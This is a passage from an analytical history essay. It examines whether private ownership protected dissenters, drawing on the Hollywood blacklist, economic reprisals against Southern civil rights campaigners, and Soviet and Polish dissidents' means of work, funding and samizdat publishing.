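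The sponsors' fear seems to have been exaggerated. Tan and Wang compared cinema takings in 26 large cities for films released within six weeks before or after *Red Channels* came out, and found that films involving people it named earned no less than others after publication. Few cinemagoers had probably read the booklet by then, so the test is better evidence against a spontaneous boycott than against an organized one. General Foods, which had dropped the actress Jean Muir from a programme, commissioned a Gallup survey on her case. Fewer than 40% of respondents had heard of her, and under 3% of those linked the case to the company.

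Hollywood's bankers were frightened too. Martin Gang, a lawyer, told Cogley that certain organizations had threatened to picket any cinema showing films with listed people, and that banks would not lend for such films. Hollywood's owners were independent of one another, but they feared the same pickets and borrowed from the same banks, so their independence did not protect dissenters as Hayek had expected.

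The blacklist also hurt people whom nobody had accused. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists who were not on the list but had worked with someone who later was. According to a Stanford GSB summary (2010), these artists' chance of finding work fell by 13%, even if they had worked together before any list existed. It fell by 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer. Success did not consistently protect artists. The drop was 16% for those who had appeared in a top-ten film, 10% for those in less successful films and 9% for Oscar winners.

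Tan and Wang found little sign that association with an accused actor harmed co-stars. If it had, those who had worked with the accused repeatedly should have suffered more than those who had done so once, leaving a smaller gap between them and the accused, but the gap was no smaller. The two studies may disagree because one measures the chance of a job and the other the number of titles. If Pontikes and her colleagues are right, though, Tan and Wang compared the accused with people who had also lost work, and so underestimated the harm an accusation did.

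### Money and a platform for the cause

In 1947 the Hollywood Ten had rich defenders. Film people bought advertisements in the trade press criticizing the committee, and stars spoke against it on two national radio broadcasts called "Hollywood Fights Back". Tan and Wang identified 537 people who joined at least one of five such protests and found that they were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to be accused later, depending on their occupation. Engels could support Marx because his income did not depend on anyone Marx had attacked, whereas Hollywood's wealthy left earned its money from the studios, which could stop paying it.

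Some supporters of the blacklist argued, as Cogley recorded, that communist sympathizers in entertainment used their incomes to help pay for communist causes. The Legion's editors introduced Robinson's confession by saying that such causes had used his "name, prestige, and money".

Blacklisted film-makers also tried to work openly. In 1954 Herbert Biberman, one of the Ten, released *Salt of the Earth*, a film about a miners' strike, with backing from a miners' union. Film laboratories refused to process it, union projectionists refused to show it, and it played in only about a dozen American cinemas. The film-makers had money but still lacked access to laboratories and most cinemas. By contrast, *The Brave One*, which reached a large audience, was a children's story about a boy and a bull.

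The content of other films changed as well. Tan and Wang scored each film by how closely its subjects resembled those of well-known films about racism, poverty and labour, and those of anti-communist films. Between 1950 and 1952 the average score moved away from the first group by about half its usual level, and it recovered later in the decade. They call the link with the accusations suggestive, which seems fair because the Korean War and competition from television came at the same time. But studios nervous about a writer's politics would presumably have been nervous about his subjects too.

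The black market therefore protected a writer's living much better than his dissent. Trumbo could keep attacking the blacklist under his own name while he earned his living from scripts sold under pseudonyms such as Robert Rich. Less talented writers, and actors however talented, had to choose between politics and work.

### Dismissals outside film

About one American worker in five was subject to a loyalty review or investigation, according to a 1958 study by the law professor Ralph Brown that Tan and Wang cite. Brown estimated that roughly ten thousand people lost their jobs. The historian Ellen Schrecker, who has relied on this figure in her histories of the period, thinks it may be too low because it leaves out rejected applicants, people who resigned under pressure and those dismissed on some other pretext. Even several times that number would have been a tiny fraction of a workforce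 of over sixty million. The reviews reached far more people than the dismissals did, and anyone under review had a reason to be careful.

Schrecker describes a two-stage process. An official body, such as a congressional committee or the FBI, first identified the suspects, and then their employers, public or private, dismissed them. She found that about a hundred academics lost their posts this way, and that other universities would seldom hire them. Hayek's account implies that they should have been fairly safe, because there were hundreds of universities, many of them private. But a dismissed professor couldn't lecture under a false name, and no university had a motive like the King brothers' for hiring him cheaply and in secret.

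In the spring of 1955 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens surveyed 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges, and published the results as *The Academic Mind* (1958). They classed nearly half as apprehensive, based on answers about their worries and the precautions they had taken. The interviews took place some months after the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, so the fear may have been greater a year or two earlier. Many of the apprehensive professors were among the most politically active. The survey therefore supports the weaker reading of Hayek's sentence, that people watch what they say because they might lose their jobs, better than the claim that fear silenced the universities.

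### Private power or the state's

No law required the studios to sack anyone, but the House committee could compel people to testify and have them jailed if they refused. An essay at Bunk, a history site, therefore understates the government's power when it argues that executives created and policed the blacklist while investigators "could only expose and intimidate". The executives met at the Waldorf on the day the House voted on the contempt citations, after the committee's chairman had asked them why they were doing nothing. The Legion's leaders were still complaining in October 1951 that the studios were indifferent to communism, so the studios had probably not been waiting for an excuse to purge their staff.

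Tan and Wang found that actors named at the committee's hearings suffered larger and longer losses than those who appeared only on private lists. This suggests that official accusations did more harm, though the people named at hearings may also have had closer ties to the Communist Party. Tan and Wang call the blacklist "outsourced repression", a term from research on Chinese local governments' use of hired thugs and neighbourhood brokers against protesters. The comparison is loose, because Chinese officials deal with these agents directly, whereas American studios mostly acted out of fear. However, according to PBS, the FBI and private anti-communist groups coordinated letter-writing campaigns that threatened employers with boycotts and bad publicity, which allowed networks to claim that the public had demanded the sackings.

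David Henderson, the economist who quoted Friedman's passage at Econlib, thought Friedman had gone too far. He argued that a producer who declined to hire Trumbo was exercising his own freedom, unless he did so because Thomas and others like him would otherwise take legal action against him. That exception covers much of what happened, since producers had watched Congress send ten of their colleagues to prison and could expect subpoenas of their own. Most plausibly, the state did use private employers, without having to give them orders, and the employers kept enough independence for a few of them to break the blacklist.

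The Fund for the Republic, which got its money from the Ford Foundation, paid for Cogley's report on the blacklist. A month after the report came out, according to Time's *Investigations*, the committee summoned Cogley to Washington to explain himself, as a way of opening an investigation into the Fund.

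## Economic reprisals against civil rights campaigners in the American South

Black civil rights campaigners in the rural South were far less likely than blacklisted screenwriters to find people who would do business with them regardless of their politics. Their employers, lenders and landlords mostly knew one another and mostly wanted segregation to continue. In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Within two months, some of those employers, lenders and landlords had begun to organize against anyone who asked a school board to obey the ruling.

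### The Citizens' Councils

The first White Citizens' Council met in Indianola, Mississippi, in July 1954. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jul 11, 1954*, the Councils' members were business, religious and civic leaders who claimed not to use violence. More than 50,000 white South Carolinians joined in the Councils' first year in the state, according to Stories of Struggle's *White Citizens’ Councils*.

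Council members dismissed Black employees, called in loans and mortgages, stopped deliveries to Black shops and put tenants off their land. Eviction was especially harsh because sharecroppers usually lived on the farm they worked and bought food on credit against the coming crop, so a landlord could take away a family's work, house and credit on the same day. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Deep South Says 'Never'* (2013) reprints a Council member's remark to the reporter John Bartlow Martin that "the white population in this county controls the money". The Councils enabled private owners to act together, and the protection Hayek described depended on their not doing so.

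Those carrying out reprisals also needed to know whom to target. Petitions to school boards had to carry parents' signatures, so the campaigners supplied the names themselves, as Venezuelans later did when they petitioned for a vote on removing their president.

It is hard to say how common reprisals were. *Intimidation Reprisal and Violence in the South's Racial Crisis*, by the American Friends Service Committee, National Council of Churches and Southern Regional Council, lists 530 cases of all three kinds in eleven states from 1955 to 1958. The cases came from newspapers, which would have missed most dismissals. Employers could also hide their reasons. Johnson (2017) describes a petitioner in Orangeburg, South Carolina, whose employer implied, when explaining his layoff, that he was bad at his job.

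### Yazoo City, Elloree and Orangeburg

In the summer of 1955, Black parents in five Mississippi cities petitioned for desegregated schools with the backing of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In Yazoo City, 53 people signed, and the Citizens' Council published their names and addresses in the local newspaper. Employers then fired signers, and lenders cancelled their credit. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, said that only two names were left by the end. The Equal Justice Initiative says that all 53 signers withdrew and that the county's NAACP branch disbanded.

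Mississippi History Now, a site run by the state archives, reports that Black activism in Mississippi fell steeply as Council chapters spread. Fear of violence probably caused some of the decline, since gunmen killed two Black men who had worked to register voters in the state that year. But publishing the signers' names exposed them to both violence and economic reprisals, and the sources on Yazoo City mostly describe lost jobs and credit.

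The same tactics worked less well in South Carolina. *The Squeeze*, from Stories of Struggle, reports that 39 parents in the town of Elloree petitioned on 5 August 1955, and that the mayor started a Citizens' Council within days. Landlords gave petitioners thirty days to leave their homes and land. Within two weeks, employers and landlords had dismissed or evicted 17 parents. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that 14 had taken their names off by 18 August. In Orangeburg, the county's main town, 57 parents signed. Clio, a guide to historic places, reports that a few signers in the two towns withdrew but many did not.

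James Sulton, an NAACP officer in Orangeburg, ran a petrol station with his brother Roy. After they signed, suppliers stopped selling them car parts on credit, and fuel distributors refused to deliver. They still had Black customers, and students at the town's two Black colleges took up the signers' cause. The president of the state NAACP collected relief money from nearby Black communities and persuaded some distributors to keep supplying Black shops. Yazoo City's signers do not seem to have had help on this scale, though the greater danger of violence in Mississippi may explain part of the difference.

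The state then targeted public employees, whom private employers could not fire. In 1956 South Carolina's legislature barred NAACP members from public employment. *Hell Is Popping Here in South Carolina* (Cunningham 2021) describes the dismissal of 21 teachers at the Elloree Training School. Teachers were among the best-paid and best-educated Black residents, but they worked for the school board, and no "self-denying ordinance" of the kind Friedman described protected them.

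That same year, Louisiana used an old law aimed at the Ku Klux Klan to demand the NAACP's membership lists. A few branches complied, and the Civil Rights Movement Archive records that their members immediately faced economic reprisals. In 1958, in a similar case from Alabama, the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep its lists secret, partly because members had lost their jobs after their names became public. Keeping the lists secret could not protect people who had to sign a petition.

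### Evictions for registering to vote

In Fayette County, Tennessee, in 1959, Black residents outnumbered white residents three to one and owned little property. When some of them registered to vote, landlords began to evict them. According to the University of Memphis, the first family evicted was the Williamses, sharecroppers who had to leave in December 1959. Shepard Towles, a Black farmer who owned his land, let them pitch a tent there. As evictions continued, Gertrude Beasley, another Black landowner, opened her farm to more families.

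White shopkeepers would not sell the families food or petrol, and doctors would not treat them. According to the University of Memphis' *Tent City*, about 13 families with more than 100 children lived in what became known as Tent City at the height of the evictions, some for over two years. BlackPast's *Tent Cities of Fayette and Haywood Counties (1960-1962)* puts the evictions in Fayette and the neighbouring county at more than 400 tenant families, so the tents can have housed only a small part of them. The Zinn Education Project reports that in December 1960 white teenagers shot into the Williamses' tent and wounded Early B. Williams in the arm. Police did not charge the teenagers.

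The federal government sued the landlords under the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which allowed it to act against people who used threats or coercion to stop others from voting in federal elections. John Doar, a Justice Department lawyer, went to Tennessee and collected fifty affidavits from sharecroppers who had kept their eviction notices. According to the Library of America (2015), the organizers of the reprisals had taken legal advice on how to prevent registration without breaking federal law. Tennessee State University's *Tent Cities of Fayette and Haywood Counties (1960-1962)* reports that the suit of December 1960 named 45 landowners, 24 merchants and a financial institution. In July 1962 a court permanently barred the landowners from interfering with voting.

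By then some families had spent two winters in tents. The law also protected only voting, so it would not have helped the parents in Yazoo City who had signed a petition about schools.

### Who could afford to be named

Besides giving their own signatures, landowners with a house and garden could feed and shelter other people and hold meetings without asking a landlord. The New Republic quotes Bob Moses, who organized voter registration in Mississippi, recalling that the state's network of Black landowners was "really our secret weapon". According to PRRAC, a civil rights research organization, these landowners housed activists and defended organizers with guns.

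The best-known example is Holmes County, Mississippi, where local farmers such as Hartman Turnbow were at the core of the movement, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Holmes County, Mississippi*. Turnbow tried to register to vote in April 1963. A month later, attackers firebombed his house, and he drove them off with a rifle and went on farming. The same page says that Black residents owned nearly 73% of the county's land. That seems too high, since Miller's *A Powerful Chronicle of Black Resilience in Holmes County, MS* (2026) describes large cotton plantations alongside the small farms. The figure may be the Black share of landowners instead of acres.

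Funeral directors, barbers, doctors and insurance agents with Black customers were also fairly safe from economic reprisals. Segregation helped them by limiting competition, since white undertakers, for example, seldom wanted Black funerals. Medgar Evers, later the NAACP's field secretary in Mississippi, had sold insurance for a company run by T. R. M. Howard, a Black surgeon and civil rights leader. Congregations paid their ministers, and churches provided most of the movement's meeting halls. But many rural preachers also farmed or worked for wages because their congregations could pay little, and plenty stayed out of the movement.

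Some campaigners worked for employers based outside the region. E. D. Nixon, who helped start the Montgomery bus boycott in 1955, was a sleeping-car porter for the Pullman Company, based in Chicago, and led the local branch of the porters' union. Rosa Parks, whose arrest set off the boycott, was a seamstress in a Montgomery department store and lost her job within weeks.

A publication with local advertisers had a harder time reaching the public than one based elsewhere. *Jet*, a Black magazine published in Chicago, could report on Orangeburg without fear of reprisals from merchants there. The *Arkansas State Press*, which Daisy and L. C. Bates published in Little Rock, lost its white advertisers after the Bateses supported integrating the city's Central High School, and it closed in 1959.

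Economic independence did not protect campaigners from violence. George Lee, a minister in Belzoni, Mississippi, who also ran a grocery and a small printing business, refused to take his name off the voting roll and was shot dead in May 1955. Gus Courts, a grocer who worked with him, held out for months after his wholesalers and bank turned against him. He survived a shooting that November and moved to Chicago. Gunmen were more likely to target people whom the white Citizens' Councils could not ruin financially, although the Councils denied any part in violence.

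### Deposits in Memphis

Even farmers who owned their land usually borrowed each spring and repaid after the harvest, so a bank could ruin them by refusing one loan. Wilkins took up Howard's proposal for a remedy, and the NAACP asked churches, unions and businesses across the country to deposit money in Tri-State Bank, a Black-owned bank in Memphis, which would lend it to farmers and shopkeepers whom white lenders had cut off. Depositors still owned their money, so a union local in Detroit, for example, could help without donating it.

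Tri-State Bank was small, opening in 1946 with assets of $240,000, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tri-State Bank*. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Great Moral and Social Force* (2022), its founder, Joseph Walker, got his start in banking through the owner of a Black bank in Indianola, the town where the Citizens' Councils later began.

AIER, a free-market research institute, reports that locals of the United Automobile Workers contributed to this "anti-freeze fund" and that Evers helped handle applications. In February 1955 an NAACP official in Washington concluded that complaints of economic pressure had "suddenly ceased to exist", but the reprisals in Yazoo City and Elloree came that summer. The fund could also do little for sharecroppers, because a bank has to lend to people who can repay. A family with no land had no collateral and, once evicted, no crop to sell.

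### Salamon's study of families who got land late

Landowners may have been more active because they owned land, or the people who managed to buy land in the segregated South may have been bolder to begin with. A New Deal programme helps somewhat to separate these explanations, because in the 1930s the federal government sold farms on easy terms to poor tenants. Thirteen of the communities it created were for Black families. According to the Oxford American, the government's plan for Mileston, in Holmes County, called for ten thousand acres, 110 families of former sharecroppers and $886,436 of capital, or about $8,000 a family.

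In the 1970s the political scientist Lester Salamon interviewed 178 participants from eight of these communities, along with 100 tenants. *The Loss and Persistence of Black-Owned Farms and Farmland* (Gilbert, Sharp and Felin 2002) reports that the participants had done better than the tenants in every respect, and that the landowners were more optimistic and felt more independent. They had also played crucial parts in the civil rights movement some twenty years after getting their farms. *From Reconstruction to Deconstruction* (Mitchell 2000) adds that landowners had higher rates than tenants of voter registration, turnout and membership in social and religious organizations.

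This is better evidence than a comparison of ordinary owners and tenants, since the families all started poor. But officials chose who got the farms, and they presumably favoured people who seemed hard-working and reliable. A lottery among applicants would have avoided this selection bias. Gilbert and colleagues cite Trend and Lett's 1986 study of one community, which reached the opposite view of the programme, and Mitchell notes that most of the Black communities did not last a generation.

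Salamon and Stephen Van Evera had earlier compared Mississippi counties and argued that fear, including fear of economic reprisal, explained low Black turnout better than apathy. Kernell's *A Re-evaluation of Black Voting in Mississippi* re-examined the question and stressed how hard it is to choose between explanations of individual behaviour. County totals are weak evidence on this because they do not show who stayed at home. More recent quantitative work has concentrated on wealth. The research team writing in The New Republic estimated that the land Black families lost between 1920 and 1997, with the income from it, would be worth about $326 billion, and said that this left out their diminished political rights.

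Once a family had paid for land the government sold them, the government could not easily take it back. But the yearly loans came from the Department of Agriculture through local offices that white residents controlled, and after 1954, according to the historian Pete Daniel, officials used farm programmes against civil rights activity. Families could also lose land through inheritance. Mitchell describes how land left without a will passed to all the heirs jointly, so an outsider could buy one heir's share and force a sale of the whole farm. By one estimate that Gilbert and colleagues cite, Black-owned farmland fell from 12 million acres in 1950 to 5.5 million in 1969.

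### What the buyer of bread knows

In the chapter that describes the socialist campaigner, Friedman also wrote that nobody who buys bread knows whether the farmer who grew the wheat was a communist or a Republican, Black or white. He concluded that an impersonal market protects people from discrimination over their views or colour.

Southern cotton farming partly supports his argument. A distant mill did not know who had picked the cotton it bought. But the grower had first needed land, seed and a spring loan, and he got these from people who knew his name and could read it in the newspaper. Cooks and petrol station owners were not anonymous to anyone they depended on.

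Friedman would have expected somebody to do business with the campaigners for profit, as the King brothers did with blacklisted writers in Hollywood. Some distributors did keep supplying Orangeburg's Black shops, and a white businessman anonymously gave many of the Fayette tents. Such people were probably rare because the Councils also punished white people who supported integration.

No law required employers in Yazoo City to dismiss the signers, though a defender of Friedman could fairly reply that southern governments had made the market much less free than he had in mind by denying most Black citizens the vote and rarely prosecuting white attackers. Friedman also pointed out that southern states never put up general legal barriers to Black ownership of property, which he credited to a belief in private property strong enough to override the wish to discriminate. By 1910 about a quarter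 of Black farm families owned land, and Tent City depended on such owners for its site.

Private ownership protected dissent in the South when the dissenters or their supporters were among the owners. Most Black southerners lacked the sympathetic employers that Hayek's argument relied on, because the owners around them were the people they opposed.

### The campaigners' boycotts

Campaigners had less power as workers every year because planters needed fewer hands, but shops still needed them as customers. In 1956 the founder of the Citizens' Councils drew up a plan that relied on the tractor and the mechanical cotton picker to remove 200,000 Black people from Mississippi within a decade.

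Black residents of Orangeburg stopped buying Coca-Cola, Sunbeam bread and Paradise ice cream because, according to Stories of Struggle's *Squeezing Back*, a Council supporter held the local franchises. Time's *The Land of Boycott* reported that Coca-Cola's sales fell around the town after a rumour that the company's bottlers had given money to the Councils, which the bottlers denied. College authorities suspended or expelled 15 students over the protests.

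The Montgomery boycotters ran a car pool to replace the buses. When insurers cancelled the policies on its cars, a Black broker in Atlanta found cover at Lloyd's of London. The buses lost most of their passengers for over a year, but it was a Supreme Court ruling that ended segregation on them. A boycott's strength also depended on how much of a town's trade came from Black customers. With a tenth of the trade they could annoy merchants, but in many southern towns their share was half or more.

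In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, voted to boycott white merchants until officials met a list of demands that included desegregating schools and hiring Black police. Watchers outside the shops took down the names of Black customers who went in. Organizers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a newsletter. Medgar Evers's brother Charles told a crowd that boycott breakers would have their necks broken, and people who ignored the boycott were attacked on several occasions.

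Seventeen merchants sued over a civil rights boycott, and a Mississippi court ordered the NAACP and over a hundred other defendants to pay them about $1.25 million for seven years of lost business. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott and that speech remains protected even if it may "embarrass others or coerce them into action". The merchants could recover only losses caused by violence.

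The ruling protected publishing the names as well as refusing to shop. By the same reasoning, the Yazoo City advertisement would probably have been lawful, because it was also a true list published to put pressure on the people named. Legislatures can more easily forbid dismissals like those that followed it, because the Court left states broad power to regulate economic activity. Since the Yazoo City dismissals, Congress has barred most private employers from dismissing people because of their race, but it has never generally banned dismissing them for their politics.

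## How opponents in the Soviet Union and Poland found work, money and paper

In Yazoo City, many separate owners had to act together to ruin a petitioner, but in the Soviet Union the state alone owned the factories, offices, printing presses and public halls. After 1945 the Polish state owned nearly as much. Both countries still had people who openly opposed the government, signing their names, speaking to foreign reporters and publishing for years. The two countries are the closest historical cases to Friedman's imaginary country, although he supposed a government that wanted to allow opposition and these governments tried to stop it.

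Evers (1989), in *Liberty of the Press under Socialism*, argued that a state that owns the newsprint, the ink and the studios has little need for censors. Two days after taking power in 1917, the Bolsheviks gave themselves the authority to close newspapers. They soon reserved paid advertising for government papers, and later seized presses and paper. By 1929 no private publishing house remained. Hungary's communist government never set up a formal censorship office, and Romania abolished its own in 1977 but still controlled the press. The Soviet Union and Poland, however, kept their censors, evidently because their governments did not trust the people who worked on the state's presses. Polish censors checked even the words on packaging, as Bertram writes in *A Community in print*.

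### Soviet jobs and the law against parasitism

Soviet officials usually dismissed critics from good jobs and then required them to find other work. A 1961 Russian decree let courts banish people for two to five years if they avoided "socially useful work", an offence known as parasitism.

The poet Joseph Brodsky, aged 23, came before a Leningrad court in February 1964 on a charge of parasitism. The journalist Frida Vigdorova took notes, although the judge ordered her to stop. According to her record, *The trial of Joseph Brodsky, 18 February 1964*, Brodsky said he had spent a year as a milling-machine operator, worked with geological groups and published two books of translations. His lawyer submitted copies of his contracts. The judge asked who had ranked him among poets. The court eventually sentenced him to five years of exile and hard labour, which the authorities commuted after a year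 and a half, according to the Hoover Institution.

Brodsky was not campaigning for anything, and Lopatina (2022), in *Secret Police and Practices of Social Control*, treats his case as part of the secret police's dealings with non-conformist young people in Leningrad. But the parasitism law was especially hard on dissenters because it closed off ways of living without a state employer. Brodsky's fees from publishers had not protected him, and savings or gifts from friends probably would not have either. Evicted families in Fayette County could camp on a neighbour's land and eat food sent by supporters, but a Soviet citizen who lived that way risked prosecution.

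Alexander Ginzburg served five years in camps and prison for compiling a record of the trial of two writers. *The Arrest of Ginzburg, February 1977* (1977), in the Soviet human rights movement's typed underground bulletin, A Chronicle of Current Events, includes his biography. After an earlier sentence, he had worked in sewage disposal and as a lathe operator, laboratory assistant and librarian. When he left prison in 1972, some officials obstructed his attempts to find even unskilled work, while others tried to prosecute him for being unemployed.

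His colleague Kronid Lyubarsky, an astronomer, faced the same problem in June 1977. The authorities gave him two weeks to find a job or be tried as a parasite, A Chronicle of Current Events reported in *Political Prisoners' Relief Fund, August 1977* (1977). He could find no work in Tarusa, the small town where he lived, and they forbade him to leave it.

A KGB memo of January 1977, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Stopping Helsinki Groups* (2018), lists the occupations of people who had formed groups to monitor Soviet compliance with the human rights promises in the Helsinki Accords. One was a firefighter. Levko Lukyanenko, a lawyer, was working as an electrician at a children's hospital. Ginzburg and the physicist Yuri Orlov had no job. Other dissidents became night watchmen or boiler-room stokers. Such jobs satisfied the parasitism law and left hours free for reading and typing. Officials also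 had little to threaten these workers with, since there were few worse jobs to move them to.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, kept a comfortable income after he lost his weapons work in 1968. He remained a member of the Academy of Sciences and drew its monthly stipend even after the government banished him to Gorky in 1980. The Academy could expel a member only by a secret vote of its members, and the authorities never risked holding one. Hayek's sentence about opposition and slow starvation is therefore not true in every case, though this exception depended on Sakharov's standing and on an institution with its own rules.

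### Solzhenitsyn's fund for prisoners' families

The Soviet government expelled the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn in February 1974, after his history of the labour camps, *The Gulag Archipelago*, began to appear abroad. He put its royalties into a fund for political prisoners and their families, which made him a patron in Friedman's sense. The Soviet government could not seize the money because he earned it in other countries, but getting it to the families was difficult.

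Ginzburg managed the fund inside the country. He kept its details private until 2 February 1977, when, expecting arrest, he gave them to foreign reporters in his flat. In three years the fund had received and distributed 270,000 roubles, which Time's *The Shcharansky Trial* converted to $360,000. About 70,000 roubles came from inside the Soviet Union. The fund helped 134 prisoners and their families in 1974, more than 700 families in 1975 and 629 in 1976. That averages about 185 roubles per family per year, a little over one month's ordinary wage. The money was not divided evenly. One Latvian told a KGB interrogator that his family had received about 1,000 roubles while he was in a camp, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The Ginzburg-Orlov Case, Feb-May 1977* (1977).

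Ginzburg said a thousand people had given to the fund. If they were all Soviet citizens, they gave about 70 roubles each, which was half a month's pay. This is a small counterexample to Friedman's premise that new causes cannot survive on many small donations, although the donors were helping prisoners' children, a less radical cause than overthrowing the economic system.

The Russian Social Fund paid for food, winter clothes, lawyers and train fares to distant camps. Its managers explained in 1977 that many prisoners had lost their jobs, or could find only temporary, badly paid work, long before their arrest, so their families had already spent their savings. Sometimes the prisoner's husband or wife then lost a job as well. The fund avoided paying for political activity, and *History of the Russian Social Fund* (Crowfoot, 2018) reports that its statute ruled out support for any organization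 or group.

The government acted against both the fund's money and its managers. In 1974 and 1975 part of the money came from abroad as certificates, until new rules stopped such gifts. Ginzburg said that afterwards he received foreign money only when visitors handed him roubles and told him the money was from Solzhenitsyn. By the summer of 1977 his successors had only what they could collect inside the country. A court sentenced Ginzburg to eight years in a labour colony, and other managers faced exile, trial or pressure to emigrate. Sergei Khodorovich, who published the statute, received a three-year sentence in 1983. The fund survived, and the authorities dropped their last case against it in the late 1980s as they released the remaining political prisoners.

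### Typewriters and carbon paper

Soviet citizens could own a typewriter but not a printing press. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, who became the first editor of the Chronicle, bought an old Olympia for 45 roubles to write her thesis, according to The New York Review of Books. Using carbon paper, she could type four copies of her poems at once, so she typed a collection eight times to produce a first run of 32. Readers then made their own copies. Russians called this samizdat, or self-publishing. It began with privately owned typewriters, which the state had no good reason to forbid because students and writers needed them.

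The Chronicle appeared from 1968 to 1983 and reported searches, trials and conditions in the camps. A Chronicle of Current Events' *The “Chronicle” in Russian* explains that the editors and their assistants typed one top copy and five carbons, and gave each of the six to a trusted person who did the same. If everyone had done so, the first round of retyping would have produced 36 new copies and the next 216. In practice many readers would have passed their copy on without retyping it.

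Suppose an issue is 30 pages long, a typist needs fifteen minutes a page, and each typing yields six copies. One typing then takes seven and a half hours. If somebody retypes one copy in every three, the editor's six copies lead to two more typings and 12 new copies. The next rounds add 24, then 48, then 96. After four rounds of retyping there are 186 copies, which have taken 31 typings and about 230 hours.

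Each round multiplies the previous one by 6*p*, where *p* is the share of copies that somebody retypes, so the rounds grow only if *p* is above one in six. At exactly one in six, every round adds six copies, for a total of 30 after four rounds. At one in ten, the total never exceeds about 15. Halving the number of willing typists, from one in three to one in six, cuts the circulation after four rounds by more than four fifths. A few arrests could therefore do a great deal of damage even if the police found few copies.

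Typists could retype the Chronicle at a table in a flat, and there was no stock for the police to seize. Because each typist bought her own paper, the bulletin cost its editors little. Three issues failed to appear on schedule between 1972 and 1974, when the KGB threatened to arrest any new editor, but the editors brought them out in May 1974. The Chronicle ended only after the police arrested its last editor, Yury Shikhanovich, in November 1983.

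The same chains carried news from readers through typists back to the editors. According to NeMoskva (2024), the bulletin was reporting events in 34 places after one year and in 233 after ten. It depended on foreigners to reach a wider public. Corti (2018), in *Samizdat 1968*, names Russian émigré journals in Paris, Frankfurt and the United States among the outlets of that period, and credits Peter Reddaway, a young lecturer in London, with translating the first eleven issues. Western radio stations broadcast such texts to the Soviet Union in Russian, so people who had never held a samizdat page could hear one despite the jamming. The outside world therefore met much of the fourth need.

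### KOR and the workers it defended

Poland's opposition also began by helping people in trouble. In June 1976 workers struck against sudden price rises. The police beat, jailed and prosecuted many of them, and managers dismissed others. That September intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR, from its Polish initials). Its members published their names. They collected money from Poles at home and abroad to support the families of dismissed and imprisoned workers and to find them lawyers and doctors.

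Solzhenitsyn's fund supported a few hundred scattered families of known political prisoners in the Soviet Union. KOR's fund paid for similar things, but it helped factory workers who had not thought of themselves as dissidents and who went back to neighbourhoods full of other workers.

Polish opponents lost their jobs too. Some earned a living by printing for the opposition. Secret printing took whole days, and the printers sometimes had to hide for several days at a time, which made it difficult to hold a normal job. Bertram describes how some dissidents worried that paying printers threatened ideological purity, but the payments were necessary.

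The largest act of resistance to economic reprisal was a strike that began in August 1980 at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk. Managers had dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and opposition activist, a few months before she was due to retire. Workers demanded that the shipyard rehire her and Lech Wałęsa, an electrician it had dismissed in 1976. The strikes spread and led to the creation of Solidarity, a legal trade union with ten million members. A sole employer can easily refuse work to a few hundred people, but it depends too much on its workforce to dismiss most of it, just as southern merchants depended too much on their Black customers to drive them all away.

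### Readers who paid for the press

The Polish opposition also earned money from publishing, which Soviet dissidents did not do by retyping texts. NOWa, an underground publishing house associated with KOR, printed and sold banned books. According to the historian Siobhan Doucette, paying readers across the country financed Polish publishers, and their numbers grew from thousands in the 1970s to millions in the 1980s.

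Commercial publishers of the kind Friedman described, who recover their costs from readers, operated in Poland despite its command economy and ban on private presses. Wciślik (2017), in *The Prefigurative Politics of Polish Dissident Social Media Activism, 1976-1990*, writes that Poles called the underground publishers "firms". According to Wciślik, these publishers could sell whatever they printed during and just after martial law, which General Jaruzelski imposed in December 1981. People bought books both for their contents and as what Wciślik calls "a form of patriotic self-taxation".

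Poland's underground book market became surprisingly developed. Publishers set up an insurance scheme that paid out when the police confiscated supplies or a court fined someone. They also formed a consortium that helped members with equipment and money and encouraged respect for authors' rights. Przedświt, one of the publishers, even released a volume of poems by an editor of the official socialist youth magazine, who had nothing to fear from the censors but would have waited two or three years for a state publisher. Some fellow publishers objected to taking risks for a party functionary.

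Publishers who relied on sales also depended on what readers would buy. Their readers paid for novels, history and news. By the middle of the decade the publishers were struggling, and they debated whether readers' demand should decide what an independent culture produced. Even with income from sales, KOR's charity and the later foreign money were still needed.

### Paper, presses and churches

KOR at first followed the Soviet method and asked readers to retype its bulletins. Doucette describes a dispute within the group over whether to start printing by machine. Jacek Kuroń, its best-known member, feared that printing machines would give the government a pretext to break up KOR. He also doubted that anyone could find enough supplies, because private people could not legally own the machines and the state controlled sales of paper. Antoni Macierewicz insisted on trying, and his side won.

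The first duplicators came from abroad. In the spring of 1976 dissidents from Lublin smuggled in a small one, and some months later others bought four more at a sale held by the American embassy in Warsaw. Publishers kept acquiring machines, largely with the help of Poles living abroad, but they also used the state's presses. In the autumn of 1977 NOWa secretly printed 3,000 copies of a novel by Tadeusz Konwicki at a state printing house, a method that became common. Producing 3,000 copies of the 30-page bulletin in the example above would have meant typing it 500 times, or nearly two years of full-time work. A former participant told Journalism Is Not a Crime that staff in many workplaces stayed after hours to print the illegal papers.

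Some state employees agreed to help opponents even though the state, as owner, refused. Friedman's picture of a campaigner who has to persuade a government mill, a government press and a government post office is weak on this point. The employees stole working time, ink and paper allocated under the state plan, and they could do so because state printing houses ran many night shifts and had too few managers to watch them all. A missing ream must have been easier to explain in a shortage economy where people routinely took things home from work.

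The publishers secretly obtained paper from state shops and made ink using a washing detergent, which earned one professor of history the nickname "Lord Comfort". They learned screen printing, and the consortium backed the building of mimeographs so good that users assumed they were smuggled imports. They also received real imports, some of them in refrigerated lorries with false walls. The police confiscated and destroyed paper, typewriters and machines, and state television regularly announced that the last underground publishing house had been closed, according to the Sejm Library (2019).

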